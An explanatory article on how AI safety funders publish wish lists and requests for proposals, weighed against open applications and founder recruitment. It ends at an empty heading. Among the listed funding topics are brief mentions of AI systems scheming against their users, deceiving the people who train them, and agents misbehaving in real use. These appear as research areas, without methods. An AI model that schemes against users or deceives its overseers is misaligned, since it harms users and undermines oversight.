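# How AI safety funders publish lists of the projects they want to fund

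## Which funders publish lists, and what the lists say

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it, especially outside AI companies and governments, depends on grants from charitable funders. Some funders help applicants work out what they would like to pay for by publishing a wish list, a public statement of the kinds of projects they hope people will propose. A wish list can be a few lines on a web forum or a formal request for proposals (RFP), which is a longer document with subject areas, selection criteria and an application process, and often a budget and a deadline. A funder that states no preferences and invites people to propose anything within its scope runs an open application.

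The Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) have published lists of projects they want to fund. All three have roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, but they differ greatly in size.

### The three funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and young projects. It belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations and is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000. Much of the money came from individual donors, and up to 2023 about 40% came from Open Philanthropy. Its official scope was anything that might improve civilisation's long-term prospects, including work on pandemics, but in its last years it focused mostly on AI risk. In August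 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. They preferred to do other work, and they thought the fund's record reflected their own judgement too closely for a new team to take over its name. They decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mostly through a pooled funding round called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, TAIF typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 and takes open applications all year.

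The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), also at EA Funds, pays for the infrastructure of the effective altruism community, and only partly for AI safety. In *Marginal funding at EAIF*, Besceli (2025), one of the fund's two managers at the time, counted 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024. Local groups took 26% of that, a mixed category of services and infrastructure 29%, and research 18%. The breakdown has no row for AI safety, which most likely falls under community building for a particular cause or career path, at 6%. According to *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2021), a report on that May's grants, the fund's managers would support a project aimed at the long-term future if the applicant had chosen them over the LTFF, if it built infrastructure, or if it spanned several causes. Most EAIF grants have been between about $10,000 and $200,000, according to *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications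 for* (Harris, 2024). The fund awarded more money in 2025, making 34 grants worth $2.4 million before the year ended. It was still looking for a full-time head in the summer of 2026, when the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* listed the job with a deadline of 11 August.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), gives far more than the LTFF. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and by the time of the name change it had helped them give away more than $4 billion. Other donors added over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) said it was on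 track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about ten times the LTFF's lifetime total. Its grants range from paying individuals to change careers to the $160 million it recently approved for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution.

### From application to grant

An application to EA Funds starts with a form, which EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* estimates will take less than an hour. The application can be quite rough. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* encourages people to apply before they have worked out every detail and to treat the form as the start of a dialogue.

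One grantmaker, the "principal investigator", then weighs the proposal's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues may also score it. If the average clears a threshold, the grant goes through. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers plan to continue making grants part-time, works the same way. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check proposals that pass it for matters such as charity law.

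That threshold is a numerical version of the funding bar, the level of expected value a proposal must reach. It changes with the money available, so the same proposal could pass one year and fail the next. The LTFF's threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023, when donations were low and applications had increased. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263.

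Coefficient Giving explained in 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. Some of its requests for proposals begin with an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application, after which it invites some applicants to write a full proposal. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* set a 500-word limit on EOIs for a 2026 call.

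Passive grantmakers choose among the applications and renewals they receive, while active grantmakers identify a project that ought to exist, find someone to start it and fund them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, lists headhunting founders as one of a grantmaker's tasks. *Project Tailwind* describes the public search for founders that Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026. Staff write on the organisation's *Apply for Funding* page that they find most opportunities through their own research and rarely fund unsolicited proposals, though several programmes do take applications. A wish list falls between active and passive grantmaking, because the funder identifies a gap but waits for someone to come forward to fill it.

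### The LTFF's list of February 2025

The LTFF had long given examples of what it would fund. In an early call, when it still worked in fixed rounds, it asked for projects costing roughly $10,000 to $100,000, such as: a few months' research on an open problem in AI alignment or strategy, a web app to relieve an operational bottleneck, a few months learning a skill such as microeconomics, or a year testing an idea that might grow into an organisation. These examples mostly showed what size and kind of project would suit the fund, and gave little idea of which problems its managers thought people were neglecting.

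In June 2021 the fund dropped its rounds, and *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* invited the public to suggest grants as well as apply for them. By early 2025 the LTFF had gone back to rounds. The first closed on Saturday 15 February, and about a day beforehand one of the fund's managers posted *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025). The writer was "particularly keen" on eight things:

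- explaining to the public how AI could cause harm, and what else it might do to society;
- securing AI systems in ways that AI companies probably would not get round to by themselves;
- extracting useful safety research from a powerful AI system that is scheming against its users;
- working out which safety research agendas could be handed to AIs, for instance because they split into questions that are easy to check;
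- new organisations in need of seed money;
- gatherings, large or small, about the transition to powerful AI;
- neglected technical research on AI governance, and programmes to build up that field;
- grants for people who want to change career into any of these.

Five of the eight items are subjects. The other three (seed money, gatherings, career changes) are ways to fund work on nearly any subject. The third item is a fairly narrow technical problem, while the fifth would cover almost any start-up within the fund's scope. The list is therefore much more informative for a researcher choosing a topic than for someone who wants to start an organization.

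A day's notice also limited what the list could do, because one evening is enough to write up an existing plan but hardly enough to conceive a new organisation, find a co-founder and budget for the first year. The writer expected to consider applications that came a few days late. The writer also told a commenter that another round would probably follow in the next quarter, so a reader with no plan in February could still have used the list in spring.

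The writer warned that other managers were excited about other areas, and that leaving an area out was "not a strong indicator" of disinterest. The warning is worth taking literally, because one person wrote the list but the LTFF made decisions by averaging scores. The omission of long-term future work outside AI is more meaningful. According to a footnote, the fund would still consider such work, but those proposals met its bar much less often.

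### How the EAIF made its list

In October 2024, the EAIF's managers asked the public for project ideas in *What should EAIF Fund?*, posted by Harri Besceli (hbesceli, 2024). The ideas were for a list of "projects we'd like to fund" on the fund's website, and for special application rounds in which the fund would look for people to carry out a particular idea, a practice called active grantmaking.

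Suggestions ranged from help for procrastinators to co-working spaces, independent audits of the big effective altruism funders, and country-specific career advice. Will Aldred proposed a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, and wondered whether the fund had already ruled one out, since a similar proposal had gone quiet some months before. Besceli answered that it had not. The EAIF's grantmaking had historically been "very passive". Its managers considered the applications that came in, and as far as Besceli knew, no strong application for such a successor had come.

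Jamie Harris, the other manager, published the fund's list on 11 December. The EAIF had money to spare, and Harris had met people with promising projects who did not know they could apply. For each of three areas, the post describes the problem, what people could do about it, and what the fund had recently paid for.

The first area is "epistemics and integrity", meaning the quality of the community's reasoning and honesty. Harris said the problem was groupthink and excessive deference to authority. Possible projects included training programmes, forecasting platforms and better ways of screening out untrustworthy applicants, and one recent grant was for a set of rationality workshops in the Netherlands. The second area is the reputation of effective altruism, which had suffered since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of the movement's funding. Harris named only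 one loosely related grant and added, "Honestly not much. Please send us requests!" The third is funding diversification, or reducing dependence on Open Philanthropy. The list mentions AI safety only as an example of a field short of money, and staff of AI labs only as possible donors.

Listing recent grants beside the projects a fund wants to support helps readers see where it has already paid for similar work and where, as with reputation, it has done little more than state an intention.

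A fourth area, "areas deprioritised by Good Ventures", has no such pattern, because it covers causes that Good Ventures had announced it would stop supporting through Open Philanthropy. Harris expected the clearest cases within the EAIF's scope to be programmes on rationality and programmes for people under 18, and hoped to fill some of the funding gap.

The first three areas on Harris's list drew on calls Besceli had held with experienced community members, but the bullet points were Harris's own, and Harris did not argue for their importance. Harris advised anyone who already had a great idea to ignore the list and apply. The post also linked to older longlists, including one from 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, where the public had left suggestions in 731 comments. Harris warned that many of these lists were hasty, some were mostly out of date, and most were partly outside the EAIF's scope,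 and that an idea's inclusion did not mean anyone strongly endorsed it.

In the comments on the post, Jeroen Willems, who ran a YouTube channel that the EAIF had once funded, asked whether outreach to a broad audience was still a priority. Harris replied that it was still in scope, and that the list left it out partly because the fund received quite a few such applications anyway. A list of this kind records where a funder feels short of good applications. Readers who treat it as a ranking of what the funder values will misjudge the areas it leaves out.

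### Documents that look like wish lists

In August 2023, while raising money, LTFF staff published fictional grants arranged by budget. They ranked the previous six months' applications by score, worked out how far down the ranking each budget would reach, drew examples at random from each band and blended them to protect the applicants. With $100,000 for half a year, the fund might pay $40,000 for a senior contractor's four-month fellowship at a leading AI safety organisation. With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 to have a blog series translated into Spanish. With $10 million, it would also pay $2,000 in travel costs for a student presenting alignment research that the managers did not think especially important. A similar post for the EAIF followed later that year, and *The Grant Decision Boundary* continued the practice with disguised versions of grants that the LTFF had narrowly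 accepted or rejected.

These posts were written to show donors where the funding bar lies and therefore what an extra dollar would fund. An applicant who mistook one for a wish list would be copying the projects a fund would support last, and in 2023 the staff asked applicants not to model their proposals on the higher tiers.

Records of past grants, such as the EAIF's May 2021 report, can also be confused with lists of wanted projects, though less seriously. They are good evidence of a funder's taste because they show which projects it gave money to. But they include only projects that somebody proposed and the managers approved, so they leave out any project that nobody has thought of proposing.

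### How much a list commits the funder

The LTFF's February list committed the fund to very little, because it described only the applications that one manager would be glad to see. Harris made a somewhat firmer commitment by writing on behalf of a fund with money available. But when a commenter doubted that small projects on epistemics achieve much, Harris conceded that some such applications might prove unconvincing and that the fund might not want to pay for them.

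Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes categories of work the funder wants to support, such as training and mentorship programmes, and keeps applications open until further notice. This commits the funder to continue reading such proposals, but the page's opening terms do not specify an amount of funding.

RFPs are usually the most important of these lists. Open Philanthropy issued one for technical AI safety research in 2025, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and other funders also use them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* closed in October 2026. The foundation expected to allocate around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and to decide within eight weeks. Arizona State University's notice to its researchers, *Funding Opportunity* (2026), gives a range of $10–30 million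 and an August closing date for a Coefficient Giving call on AI and global health. Applicants can use such details to judge whether a proposal is worth a month of work.

Both sums were expectations, however, which a funder can revise. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for an RFP on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, staff announced in an update to the *Request for Proposals* that they were winding down the fund behind the RFP. They would still evaluate the proposals they had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than originally announced.

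## The case for lists: drawing out proposals that would not otherwise come

Funders write lists because they think they are missing good proposals. The argument goes like this:

1. Some good projects go unproposed because the people who could carry them out do not know that a funder wants such work, or that they could get a grant for it.
2. A funder can tell these people cheaply, by publishing a list.
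3. Some of them then apply who would not have applied otherwise.
4. Enough of the new proposals are good, and the funder has enough staff to recognise and fund them.

The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the whole case can fail on it.

Grantmakers' experience supports the first. One LTFF manager wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that many grants the manager wanted to make "never cross our desk", because potential applicants found the fund intimidating or did not realise that it would pay for their idea. The manager offered to talk to anyone who had an idea for helping the long-term future but no plan to apply for a grant, and many colleagues at EA Funds made the same offer. Requests the manager wanted but rarely saw included savings to live on during a career change and grants that let the holder switch projects halfway. Even a reader of the post had to ask whether academic projects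 could get money, and the manager replied that the fund supported them "all the time".

A list helps people who do not know what a funder wants, but it may do little for people who are intimidated because they feel the funder would not want them. A long technical list could put them off further. The LTFF manager's remedy for this intimidation was a conversation.

### The 2025 technical safety RFP

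In early 2025, Open Philanthropy made a much larger attempt to reach potential applicants with *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It had issued a narrower call in 2021, for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. This time it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the proposals were good enough. It named 21 research areas in five clusters, starred the areas it most wanted to fund, and put a dagger beside those where it would set a high bar.

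| Cluster | What the research tries to do | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Provoke AI systems into breaking their developers' rules, and build systems that hold up | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | Find out when models might deceive the people who train and assess them | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Use a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour | 7 | 1 | 1 |
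| Trust from first principles | Predict behaviour in a principled way, without anyone having to understand each model in detail | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Think more clearly about the risks, or find entirely new ways to align superintelligent AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight stars went to the first two clusters, where researchers mostly run experiments on existing models.

The list came with a long companion guide, in which Open Philanthropy (2025) described about a hundred example projects and linked to hundreds of papers and blog posts. It included specific advice on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Many researchers in that field were working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's internal activity into distinct concepts, or "features". Open Philanthropy wanted people to look beyond the tool, and required applicants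 to name which of its limitations their project would address. One suggested project was to search for features that sparse autoencoders miss because the network represents them in a more complicated way than the tool assumes. Open Philanthropy also asked for benchmarks, which a researcher could create by building networks that carry out a known algorithm and testing whether an interpretability method recovers it.

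One of the two theory topics, on misbehaviour too rare to show up in testing, had a star. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion responses, testers who sample a million will almost certainly see nothing, but a popular model will eventually produce a billion. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to estimate such small probabilities from the structure of the model's internal activity, and preferred test cases where researchers could still check the answer by brute-force sampling. A statistician who had never thought about AI safety could read this entry and recognise a problem worth working on, as the argument for lists predicts.

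The three areas marked with daggers were more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" (entirely new research agendas for aligning superintelligence). The guide gave much the same reasons for each. Progress had been poor relative to the topic's appeal, and Open Philanthropy's staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". They encouraged anyone considering several areas to choose a different one. For moonshots, however, they expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, which would let applicants develop an idea before asking for the full sum.

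For these topics, the list may well have reduced the number of proposals. A philosopher with a strong idea about AI risk, who would have sent it to a funder with no stated preferences, might have seen the dagger and decided not to apply. The warning was still useful to applicants because they learned of the high bar before writing a proposal.

Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its choice of areas was "biased" towards those its evaluators knew, and denied that they were objectively the most important. It gave priority to applications in those areas but would fund some work outside them. Such a list depends a good deal on who works for the funder. One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers later wrote that they knew interpretability and theory much less well than their colleague Jake Mendel, so without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in those areas. Some critics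 think the remaining gaps in the team's knowledge are serious.

### How the RFP lowered the cost of applying

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, a single project, a professor's new lab or a whole new organisation. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and welcomed EOIs even from people who were not sure they would accept a grant. These terms make applying somewhat less intimidating, because someone whose EOI is rejected has lost perhaps an afternoon's work.

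On the forum page where Open Philanthropy (2025) announced the RFP, a reader new to applying for AI safety grants asked whether a university group could seek money for a research project, and how proposals tend to fail. The reply was that machine learning experiments might qualify, and that common failings included ignoring the eligibility criteria, not knowing or not going beyond earlier work, and having nobody on the team with experience of machine learning projects. Applicants could correct the first by reading the RFP more carefully, and could start on earlier work with the papers that the guide linked to. Lack of experience is harder to fix, and Open Philanthropy advised working with someone experienced or finding a mentor.

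The list was also useful to people who were not applying for funding. Someone trying to move into the field wrote that they used it when asking for help, to get others thinking about which experiments to run or skills to learn. Publishing the list also let researchers dispute it openly. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's guide wanted more emphasis on training AI systems to do what their developers intend, and another doubted that most such research would change what AI companies do.

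The second premise, that lists take little work to write, holds better for short lists than for Open Philanthropy's guide, which had 21 sections. A fund manager can write eight bullet points in an evening. But according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which advertises a fellowship with the funder's technical safety team, writing one section of an RFP usually takes a time-intensive literature review and consultation with many outside experts. Once a list is written, though, another thousand people can read it without any more work from the funder.

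### Grantmakers who elicit proposals

In late 2025, while recruiting new colleagues, Mendel, who had joined the team about a year earlier, argued more broadly that grantmakers *elicit* proposals as well as judge them. Mendel spent most of the working week on this, writing RFPs, pitching research agendas to promising researchers, and steering applicants towards better-targeted or more ambitious plans. On this view, some excellent proposals are submitted only because a grantmaker helped to bring them about. Mendel contrasted this with how some people imagine the job, as sorting a big pile of proposals. If that were the whole job, a new grantmaker would add little, because anyone would approve the excellent proposals and only the borderline ones would need careful judgement.

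Mendel noted that the team made $40 million in technical safety grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025. Mendel thought each dollar was having about as much impact as before, so the extra money was not simply going to weaker projects. This is the team's own assessment, from a post meant to recruit new members.

The increase is also hard to credit to the RFP. If the funder spent the RFP's planned $40 million entirely within 2025, that would account for about two-fifths of the extra $100 million, and some of the grantees would surely have applied anyway. Meanwhile the team tripled its headcount, so the amount granted per person rose only slightly, as one would expect if a shortage of grantmakers, more than a shortage of proposals, was limiting grants.

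Mendel's best example of eliciting does not involve a list either. Jason Gross had asked for $10,000 for computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged grander plans over several conversations, and Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that programs behave as intended. They started a company, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. By Mendel's account this began about a year before the post, so probably before the RFP opened. The story is good evidence that talking to applicants can improve their plans, but Gross had already come forward with a request, so a list could have contributed only by bringing more people like him to talk to funders.

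### What came of the RFP

Open Philanthropy called the RFP "partly an experiment" to learn about the demand for funding in AI safety research, but it does not appear to have published how many EOIs it received or how many grants resulted. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, counts 226 public AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy in 2025. That total includes grants made outside the RFP, and the digest attributes most of Open Philanthropy's grants to the funder's own research rather than to applications.

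The number of EOIs would have been hard to interpret in any case, since Open Philanthropy had invited them from people with only a mild interest in a grant. It would be more useful to know how many grantees would have sought money for the same work without seeing the RFP. One question on the application form could have provided a rough answer.

Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant through the RFP for Redwood Research to collaborate with outside researchers on related projects. Redwood was already an established AI safety organisation, so the list did not bring it into the field, although some of its collaborators may have been new. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won two grants, which TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute there, announced as the university's first from this call. However, Granted AI, a website about grants, reports that Sun had already received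 AI safety funding from Schmidt Sciences earlier that year, so the RFP may not have brought a new institution into the field. No grantee seems to have said publicly that the RFP drew them into AI safety.

The RFP clearly had no shortage of applicants. The form stayed open for three months after the April deadline, mainly for people staff had told to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest. On the updated page, Coefficient Giving warned that replies would be slower than normal because staff had mostly moved on to other stages of the project. It had originally promised a decision within about two months of applying, but changed this to about two months from the full proposal.

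By the end of the year the team wanted to reopen the RFP, perhaps permanently. According to the job notice Mendel was promoting, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), researchers had shown "substantial interest" throughout 2025, but the team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" even promising proposals. A list adds little when the funder cannot properly investigate the good proposals it already has. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact, and it had closed its AI governance RFP to free staff for headhunting, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

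### The Alignment Project

Better figures exist for a similar call in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications. By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had helped raise the fund to £27 million.

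This call was also a wish list. The Alignment Project's staff wrote that they had deliberately concentrated on areas they thought the AI safety community underrated, though they also welcomed relevant ideas that were not on the list. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) collected the areas in eleven posts, most of them on an academic discipline or a branch of machine learning, such as computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, or cognitive science. Open Philanthropy had mostly arranged its areas by safety problem. Arranging them by discipline probably suits outsiders better, because an economist can go straight to the economics questions without first learning how AI safety researchers divide up their field. Like Open Philanthropy, however, UK AISI was biased towards what it already knew. Its staff explain in *Our priority research areas* that some subfields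 have more detail largely because they or their collaborators had focused on them.

The institute also looked for applicants outside the usual places. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads the new alignment organisation Resolution, posted about the fund and a related conference on a chat forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Irving (2025) explained in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a core aim was to get more experts in theory and software verification working on safety, including people new to the subject. When a reader asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with a link to that section of the research agenda. Without a published list, Irving would have had to write out an answer for each person who asked.

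Some of the grants suggest that this approach worked. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received funding to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to controlling AI systems, which fits the call's economics section. Other grants went to people already in the field, such as the staff of LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI.

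The Alignment Project's 800 applications are decent evidence that a well-publicised call with named topics can attract many applicants, including some from outside AI safety. They are weaker evidence that the list itself attracted them, because the project also offered up to £1 million per project, free computing and government backing. An open call without a list might have attracted nearly as many people on the same terms.

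The institute seems to have planned for the extra work better than Open Philanthropy did. The official notice, *The Alignment Project*, allowed one week for assessing expressions of interest, then four weeks for each shortlisted applicant to refine a full proposal with a "research sponsor". This combines a list with the kind of conversation Mendel had with Gross, but offers the conversation only to the most promising eighth of applicants.

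When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it said a second round would open in summer 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. Newcomers who were preparing a proposal for the summer will have had to seek funding elsewhere.

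## Two rival approaches: open applications and recruiting founders

A list works only if the funder knows what to ask for and a capable person reads it and responds. Supporters of open applications doubt that funders can know in advance which projects they will want. Supporters of recruiting founders think that funders often know what is missing, but that publishing a list attracts few people who could build it.

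### The case for open applications

EA Funds argued for open applications in August 2026, when it launched TAIF, the LTFF's successor. In its view, funders who start with their own idea of what should exist and then look for someone to build it do well with ideas that somebody has already noticed. A fund that accepts applications from anyone at any time can also find projects "nobody thought to ask for", and EA Funds expected a meaningful share of TAIF's best grants to go to such projects.

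This argument is strongest for small, early grants. EA Funds expects most of TAIF's grants to achieve little or nothing, and relies on an occasional big success to justify the rest. If results are that uneven, the fund's main task is to find the rare big success, which is the kind of project a grantmaker is least likely to have described on a list.

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, may be an example. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it was a side project in 2019, when some students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative thought there should be a summer programme. They got $250,000, and MATS became one of the funder's most important grantees. This is a single case, and the funder chose it knowing how it had turned out. A 2019 list might also have covered the idea in general terms, because the funder was mostly paying for training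 programmes and young research centres at the time.

EA Funds also argued that opportunities rarely come up on a funder's schedule. Someone who cannot get money in time may start a PhD or take a secure job instead. But accepting applications at any time does not guarantee quick decisions. EA Funds declined to promise response times until it was sure it could meet them, and warned that the first few months would be slow.

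EA Funds thinks the field most needs new organisations, and that the number of people willing to start one depends partly on how difficult and risky it is to try. For most people, trying means months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a safe job. Whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders do not make grants that small. TAIF began with about $1 million, enough for forty such grants but only six of $150,000. Unless it raises more, it can test this theory only on a small scale.

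TAIF accepts open applications but will not fund work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless the work also concerns AI. EA Funds also counts RFPs among the useful things a fund can do. Its staff see thousands of applications, notice what is missing, and can then ask for it. On this view, open applications come first and improve the later list, as when Harris left broad outreach off the EAIF's list.

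### The case for recruiting founders

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, argued in late 2025 that most activities that would help the world cope with transformative AI had no significant project behind them. Muehlhauser's main explanation was that funders "don't receive promising applications for most desirable activities". The gaps he named were:

- policy advice and advocacy in important countries that the field has neglected;
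- better model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave;
- security software, for instance to let a company develop and run its models entirely on hardware that keeps data hidden from outsiders, or to block attempts to steal them;
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use;
- ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis;
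- a more robust system for reporting AI incidents;
- technology for checking that countries are keeping to AI treaties.

Some of these projects need rare expertise. The people who could write the security software, for example, probably already have well-paid jobs and little reason to read grant announcements.

Muehlhauser, writing for Coefficient Giving again in May 2026, described three sources of grants. Some start as incoming proposals, which the grantmaker often helps to reshape. Others are renewals, where staff especially want to expand the best performers. The rest go to new projects that staff build around a founder they have recruited. For these, staff have to find the gap, outline the organisation, find a founder, persuade them to take the money, and adapt the plan to their strengths. Applicants who send in their own proposals have already done most of this.

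Muehlhauser wrote that recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than either of the other routes. His team had moved towards it anyway because they now expected powerful AI sooner and still had no good applications for many critical gaps. He reported "strong success" with it so far, but gave no figures.

One commenter could not see why a shortage of staff should leave money unspent. The commenter had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, another AI safety funder, where temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. The commenter named five organisations that could use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have funding gaps because they want money from other funders, because they would spend extra money on work below Coefficient Giving's funding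 bar, or because they are waiting for staff to investigate them. He also expected most of his team's new staff time to go into strategy and recruiting founders, which need much more time and context than answering applications.

The shortage of staff is therefore partly a result of recruiting founders. A funder that only chose among applications could give out the same money with fewer people. Recruiting is worth the extra work only if the recruited projects are much better than the ones that would have applied. So far, the main evidence that they are is the judgement of the people doing the recruiting.

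### Why the AI governance RFP closed

Muehlhauser's employer had also tried a list. Coefficient Giving's RFP on AI governance asked for expressions of interest in six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as security standards and ways to test models;
- government policy, in enough detail for policymakers to debate it;
- policies that leading AI companies could adopt or have to follow;
- international governance;
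- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong.

The first form would take someone with a plan an hour at most, and most applicants would hear back within a week. Staff meant to keep the form open indefinitely but warned that they might have to pause it if they could not keep up. They closed it on 25 January 2026, seven weeks after the deadline for the jobs Muehlhauser had been advertising. They explained that they wanted to spend more of their time identifying and filling critical gaps themselves.

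The RFP's list may have failed to bring about the projects it asked for. Its examples of projects worth funding included a database of AI incidents, tools for monitoring AI systems, and a website tracking AI companies' safety commitments. Muehlhauser was still naming incident reporting and monitoring as gaps in late 2025, and in May 2026 he wanted a credible scorecard of AI companies.

However, the RFP was not well designed to attract founders. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and for research it preferred people with a track record who worked with established institutions. It suited a think tank planning its next report better than someone deciding whether to leave a job to start an organisation. The remaining gaps are therefore stronger evidence against this list than against lists in general.

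The evidence better supports the other reading, that staff were simply short of time. Coefficient Giving said it was excited about the applications it had funded and would probably open more governance RFPs. Muehlhauser wrote that "we'd rather have the staff capacity to do both!", meaning recruit founders and run the RFP. Coefficient Giving's other teams kept using RFPs. The biosecurity call stayed open until 11 May 2026, and in September Coefficient Giving issued a new one for people who want to start or expand funds in global health and wellbeing.

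Still, when the governance team had to choose, it gave up the RFP and kept recruiting. Its staff must have thought their time was better spent looking for founders than reading expressions of interest. Their closing notice did not include the number of applicants or grants, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they were right.

### Lists that recruit founders

A list can also be a way of recruiting. In 2025, before Open Philanthropy changed its name, one of its grantmakers, Julian Hazell, published *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*. Hazell wanted:

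1. a programme to teach experienced security engineers about AI;
2. a research organisation for technical AI governance;
3. a team to look for AI agents misbehaving in real use;
4. a communications firm for AI safety groups;
5. an independent monitor of the leading AI companies;
6. literature reviews that experts keep up to date;
7. a detailed plan for spending $10 billion on AI safety and resilience;
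8. AI tools for checking facts;
9. AI agents that audit companies' compliance;
10. an organisation to track AI's effects on the economy.

For each project, Hazell suggested what the first few months could look like. Someone monitoring AI companies, for example, could start by following their blogs, papers and job adverts, then publish a few short analyses to see what readers found useful. Suggestions like this give a would-be founder far more practical help than the name of a subject area, and a reader could try the work for a few weekends before asking for money. Hazell was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, and advised readers to develop their own vision and warned that applying did not guarantee funding.

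At least two of these projects reappeared among Muehlhauser's gaps: tools for catching dangerous AI behaviour in real use, and the company scorecard. But others had already tried the scorecard idea. A commenter on Hazell's post listed four existing efforts to rate or track AI companies, two of them run by the same person working alone. Muehlhauser later asked for a "high-credibility" scorecard, so he may have wanted a stronger team more than a first attempt.

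In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published its own list of ideas as part of Project Tailwind, its public search for founders. *Build something important* says that every idea has the backing of a grantmaker who has considered the problem and would like to pay someone to solve it. It also says that the list is far from comprehensive and that "the best founders will bring their own conviction." Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise says that people with a better idea should pitch it. The list is partly an advertisement that shows capable people what sort of problem they could take on, even if they choose a different one.

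Besides publishing its list, Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, contacting people directly and holding pitch days with other organisations, according to its *About Project Tailwind*. This differs little from an ordinary RFP, and the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* lists Tailwind as a "Request for Proposals".

Tailwind's smallest grants are normally $200,000 and fund 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Its largest could exceed $200 million. TAIF's grants are typically below $150,000, so a student who needs $25,000 for a pilot could go to TAIF, while an engineer leaving an AI company to build a team could go to Tailwind. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at the leading AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. But Tailwind's staff do not expect to answer every submission and may stop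 accepting them if too many arrive, so it could run into the same limit as the governance RFP.

Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* describes a slower method, which starts with a listed problem and pays someone to work out what to do about it. Participants receive roughly their current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years, and then pitch a project, with no guarantee of a grant. The first group will work on AI security problems such as preventing the theft of models and verifying how people use large amounts of computing power.

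### The Future Fund's results in 2022

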